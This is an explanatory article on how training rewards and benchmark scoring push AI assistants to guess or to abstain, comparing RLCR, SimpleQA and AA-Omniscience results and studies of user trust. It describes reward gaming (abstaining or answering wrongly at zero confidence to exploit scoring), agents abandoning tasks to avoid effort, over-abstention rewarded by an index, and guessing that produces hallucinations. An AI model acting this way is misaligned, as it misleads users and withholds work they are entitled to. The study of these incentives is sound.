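Damani and colleagues also trained a model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. It matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%), but its calibration error was 0.31 instead of 0.03. The comparison favours RLCR, because the researchers told the abstaining model never to abstain and asked it for a confidence it had not learned to give. It also doesn't measure which model would better decide when to abstain.

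| Criterion | Abstention reward | Confidence reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information for the user | An answer or "I don't know", based on one threshold | An answer and a probability, which the user can compare with any threshold |
| Stability of training | The assistant may abstain on everything | The assistant may use only a few confidence values |
| Need for answer keys | During training | During training, and again to check calibration on new topics |
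| Ways to game the score | Abstaining whenever the grader often rejects correct answers | Giving a wrong answer on purpose with zero confidence, if the confidence penalty is too large |

A confidence reward makes collapse less likely because the assistant can avoid losing points by lowering its stated confidence while it keeps answering. Suppose it claims 90% confidence on questions it gets right 10% of the time. It loses an average of 0.63 points per question, but if it lowers its stated confidence to 10%, it gains an average of 0.01 points. With an abstention reward, it could avoid such losses only by answering less often, at least until it learned more.

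Grading mistakes are also easier to correct after training if the assistant was taught to state its confidence rather than to abstain. If the grader rejects half of an assistant's correct answers, a confidence reward teaches it to say 40% when it is right 80% of the time. Developers can discover this by checking some answers by hand, and then adjust the stated confidence. An assistant trained to abstain below 50% would have withheld those answers, so developers would have to ask it to guess before they could check them.

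The two rewards also differ in how much they encourage effort. An abstention reward of 0.6 led the rater who could look up a date to abstain, because the work needed to raise the chance of being right from 50% to 80% was equivalent to losing 0.35 points. Under the RLCR reward, an assistant with the same choice earns 0.25 by guessing and 0.64 − 0.35 = 0.29 by doing the extra work, so the work is worthwhile. The incentive is weaker on hard questions, where raising the chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 points under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under plain accuracy. An assistant that is penalized for long reasoning may therefore stop trying and honestly report that its answer is probably wrong.

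## Benchmarks and released models: abstention and hallucination as observed

In the training experiments, researchers chose the reward and could compare models trained with and without it. Developers of released assistants rarely disclose how they reward abstention, so outsiders have to infer it from the assistants' behavior. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Developers also advertise their benchmark scores, so they have little reason to teach an assistant to say "I don't know" if that lowers its score.

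### How popular benchmarks score "I don't know"

For a 2025 preprint, researchers at OpenAI checked how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine give it no credit at all.

| How the benchmark scores a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | MATH, Omni-MATH, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
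| Checks by a computer program | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" can score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. Language models grade four of the ten benchmarks and occasionally accept wrong answers, which also rewards guessing.

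The problem extends beyond trivia to programming. SWE-bench grades an assistant's software repairs by running tests on them. An assistant that reports that it couldn't find the bug scores the same as one that submits a broken repair, though the broken repair could waste hours of a programmer's time.

OpenAI acknowledges that benchmarks don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that they motivate developers to build models that guess. It also argues that one good hallucination test makes little difference alongside hundreds of tests that count only right answers, so its researchers want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding new ones. Their review shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it.

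Some rankings have since started to reward abstention. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. One of them, AA-Omniscience, measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, and this measure makes up 5% of the index. Five others, which together make up half of the index, are pass-or-fail tests in which a wrong answer scores no lower than giving up.

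Penalties in these tests don't always make abstaining worthwhile. AutomationBench, another part of the index, has agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software. An agent scores zero if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, but it also scores zero if it does nothing, so trying never lowers its score. Subtracting points for damage would give it a reason to stop when unsure.

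Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, outside the index, in which one material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. This gives an assistant a reason to leave a doubtful claim out of a long document, unless the criteria require that claim.

Agents can also abstain to avoid work. AA-Briefcase, which is part of the index, gives agents long business tasks and a tool for abandoning them. The instructions allow agents to use the tool only if they conclude that a task is genuinely impossible, and not "to escape difficulty". This rule separates honest abstention from effort-saving abstention, but it doesn't ensure that agents comply. To check, researchers would need to include some tasks they know are impossible and see whether agents abandon only those.

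### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates the effect of accuracy scoring with two of its own 2025 models. The first three rows below show their published results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The last two rows are derived from those results.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right when answering | 46% | 24% |
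| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 4%, so almost anyone who minds being misled would prefer it.

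Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the other model and got two more right. If the two models had learned the same facts, only about 4% of o4-mini's extra answers would have been right, which is little better than wild guessing. However, the models differ in more than how often they guess, and o4-mini may have learned some facts that the other model didn't.

If an error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds, both models in the comparison scored below zero, which is the score an assistant would get by saying "I don't know" to every question. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on more than half of the questions, answered too many.

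### Stating the scoring in the prompt

These models had to decide when to answer without being told the penalty for an error. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four released models with prompts that stated the scoring, using thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. They found overconfidence at the two highest thresholds, where an error loses 3 or 9 points.

These penalties are severe even for an assistant that is usually right. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It scores 80 points if errors carry no penalty, 60 if the penalty is 1 point per error, 20 if it is 3, and −100 if it is 9. With the 9-point penalty, it would do better to abstain on everything. To do well at every threshold, it has to recognize which answers are doubtful and withhold more of them as the penalty rises.

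Kalai and colleagues say their experiment is not a controlled comparison of models. It is more useful for testing whether assistants follow a stated rule than for ranking them. The result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' observation that, during training, a small model abstained about equally often whatever risk level the prompt stated.

The OpenAI preprint suggests auditing an assistant by comparing its right and wrong answers across confidence thresholds. In an invented example, an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions at a threshold of 50% and gets 60 right. At 90%, it answers 75 and gets 58 right. It is more cautious at the higher threshold, and three of the five answers it dropped were wrong. But only 77% of the remaining answers are right, so it must be answering many questions on which its chance of being right is below 90%. An average above 90% would not prove that it was respecting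 the threshold, because many easy questions could offset some reckless guesses.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test of how often models guess. Its original 6,000 questions, drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources, span 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. Models must work from memory, without search or other tools.

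Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error costs 1 point and the confidence threshold is 50%. The hallucination rate is

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

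The denominator of the hallucination rate contains every response that wasn't fully correct. A rate of 60% means that 60% of those responses were wrong and the rest were abstentions or partly right, not that 60% of all the model's answers were false.

Artificial Analysis doesn't list abstention rates among its headline results, but one can estimate them from any two of the three measures. If $n$ is the net score as a fraction, accuracy is

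$$a = \frac{n+h}{1+h}.$$

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score in October 2026, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy was about 59%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its responses were wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
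| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

(The second row sums to 101% because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 attempted nearly everything and was right on roughly three-quarters of its attempts. Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer and was right on over 90% of the rest. Carbon scores higher if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 35%, and Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty is smaller.

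Not all newer models are more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it gives wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 30%, or about 18% of all questions.

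Models don't seem to have gained much on this benchmark from seeing its public questions in training. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

### Why a high hallucination rate can be misleading

A well-calibrated assistant can have a high hallucination rate. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and has no idea about another 20. It answers the first 100, getting 80 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because the 40 responses that weren't correct include 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. Yet it followed the 50% threshold, and no other policy would have given it a higher expected net score.

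The rate is also a poor guide to how often users will encounter false statements. One assistant might get 90% of questions right and 6% wrong and abstain on 4%, while another gets 20% right and 40% wrong and abstains on 40%. The first has a hallucination rate of 60% and the second 50%, although the second makes nearly seven times as many errors. An assistant can also get a rate of zero by never answering.

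The net score avoids these problems, but the Intelligence Index doesn't use it. The index adds accuracy, weighted at 10%, to 1 minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%. This combination can reward over-abstention. For example, an assistant that gets 90 out of 100 questions right, gets five wrong and abstains on the other five would score lower than a version that also says "I don't know" to five questions it could have answered correctly.

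| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Contribution to the index (maximum 15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers what it knows | 90 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 9.0 + 2.5 = 11.5 |
| Withholds five correct answers | 85 | 5 | 10 | 33% | 8.5 + 3.3 = 11.8 |

The second version has no more knowledge and makes the same five errors, but it scores higher because its extra abstentions increase the denominator of the hallucination rate, which lowers the rate.

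More generally, for an assistant with accuracy $a$ and hallucination rate $h$, answering one more question raises the combined score only if its chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2(1-a) + (1-h)}.$$

This threshold is one third for an assistant that has so far abstained on everything, and about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It is close to 100% for Claude Fable 5.1, so that model would gain almost nothing from one more correct answer. The index therefore applies a different threshold to each model, often a stricter one to models that know more. There is no evidence that developers exploit this, and using the net score instead would fix it.

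### A year of changes

When AA-Omniscience first appeared in November 2025, most models guessed too often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points despite a hallucination rate of 88%. By the formula above, it answered about 54% of the questions correctly and about 41% incorrectly.

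Eleven months later, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of questions, while its share of correct answers was only about five points higher. Carbon's knowledge may have grown by more than this, because it was tested on a later version without the easiest questions, a change that lowered most models' scores. But most of the drop in errors must still have come from declining to answer, because five more correct answers per 100 questions can't account for 36 fewer wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) likewise attributes another Google model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Argon's hallucination rate of 4% was the lowest in October 2026.

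This resembles the effect of the ternary reward in the TruthRL experiment, where errors fell sharply and correct answers changed little. But we can't infer from the scores that Google used such a reward. Successive models differ in size, training data and many training methods, and a hidden instruction to abstain when unsure could also have contributed.

The ranking of developers has also changed. When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, with the small Claude 4.5 Haiku at 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In later results from Artificial Analysis, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 17%. A developer's more capable models don't necessarily abstain as readily as its small ones; Fable 5.1, for example, had an estimated hallucination rate of 69%.

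Developers' announcements often make such changes hard to see. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, had risen from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. The accuracy score doesn't show how many of the other 27.9% of questions Gemini 3 Pro answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer. About 25% of all its responses were wrong if it guessed as readily there as on AA-Omniscience, but almost none were if it abstained whenever it didn't know.

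### Search tools

Most people use assistants that can search the web for many facts the model can't recall, so the AA-Omniscience results probably overstate how often these assistants get facts wrong. The results are still useful for studying abstention because they show what a model does when it can't find the answer.

Google DeepMind's announcement also covers FACTS, a group of tests that includes one with search and one that relies on memory. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55% on the search test and 35% on the memory test. An assistant with search can thus become more reliable without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

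But the incentive to guess remains whenever a search finds nothing reliable. According to the OpenAI preprint, search also may not help with other kinds of mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Some questions have no answer to find, because nobody recorded the fact or the question is ambiguous.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on a benchmark of 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises, subjective answers or outdated information. An assistant should abstain on these questions however much it knows, because the problem is with the question.

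Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions, which this training concentrates on. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in a more controlled experiment on unsolvable maths problems. They largely reversed it by adding unanswerable problems to the training data, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. OpenAI gives one reason why a model with more knowledge isn't automatically better at recognizing its limits. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, but a model with some knowledge of it has the harder task of judging whether that knowledge is enough. The example also suggests that a low error rate doesn't always indicate good self-knowledge, because the small model can avoid errors with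 very little of it.

In *AbstentionBench*, models abstained more often when given a carefully written system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. Kirichenko and colleagues do not think this solves the underlying problem, which they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. The models they tested are more than a year old, and results on AA-Omniscience since then show how quickly abstention can increase. But the questions in AA-Omniscience have answers, so a model could have learned to admit gaps in its memory while still accepting false premises.

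### Whether users want an assistant that abstains

One objection to rewarding honest abstention is that people will stop using an assistant that often says "I don't know". Someone who asks Gemini 4 Carbon questions like those in AA-Omniscience would not get a full answer more than a third of the time, and could easily switch to an assistant that always gives one. Raters' dislike of refusals and hedges suggests that missing answers would annoy many people. If so, developers who reward abstention could lose customers to those who don't.

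Experiments on how people respond to stated uncertainty partly support the objection. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its responses included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but they answered more questions correctly.

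The improvement seems to have come from participants following fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. Kim and colleagues treat this explanation as exploratory. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. An assistant trained to express doubt may therefore not help people much if it does so in a way they overlook.

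Lower trust can lead to better decisions if the assistant hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, while a user working alone would get 60% of any group of them right. A user who always follows the assistant gets 70 right. Now suppose the assistant hedges on 30 answers, of which only 12 are right, and the user answers those 30 questions alone. They get 58 right by following the other 70 answers and 18 right on their own, for a total of 76. If the assistant hedged on 30 answers at random, the user would get 67 right, fewer than by always following it.

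People need such signals because they judge an assistant's reliability poorly without them. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. When readers saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

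The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. Readers' confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's knowledge stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from the new wording.

The two studies show that honest uncertainty can improve decisions and perceptions during an experiment, but neither settles the commercial objection. People might still prefer a more confident assistant over months of use, especially if they rarely find out which of its answers were wrong. Companies could test this by varying how readily an assistant abstains and measuring how many users return. They would also need to check how often the answers misled people, because users won't leave over errors they don't notice.

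The OpenAI preprint notes that, besides saying "I don't know", an assistant can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. Benchmarks that sort every response into correct, wrong and abstained can miss how useful such replies are to the user. AA-Omniscience has a category for partly right answers, but they get no points in its net score.

How much abstention people will accept probably also depends on the stakes. Someone settling a bet about a film may want a best guess, while a pharmacist checking a dose may prefer no answer to a wrong one. Which of the two models in the table scores higher depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 points per 100 questions and Carbon scores 59. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5.1 scores about 2 and Carbon about 45. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.1 scores about −130 and Carbon about 15.

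These figures assume that each model keeps answering the same questions. A model told the penalty might abstain more often, so a single assistant could serve both the pharmacist and the person settling a bet. A pharmacy's software could state a 90% threshold in the prompt, and a quiz app could ask for a best guess. But Kalai and colleagues found overconfidence at thresholds of 75% and 90%, the settings someone checking a drug dose would need.
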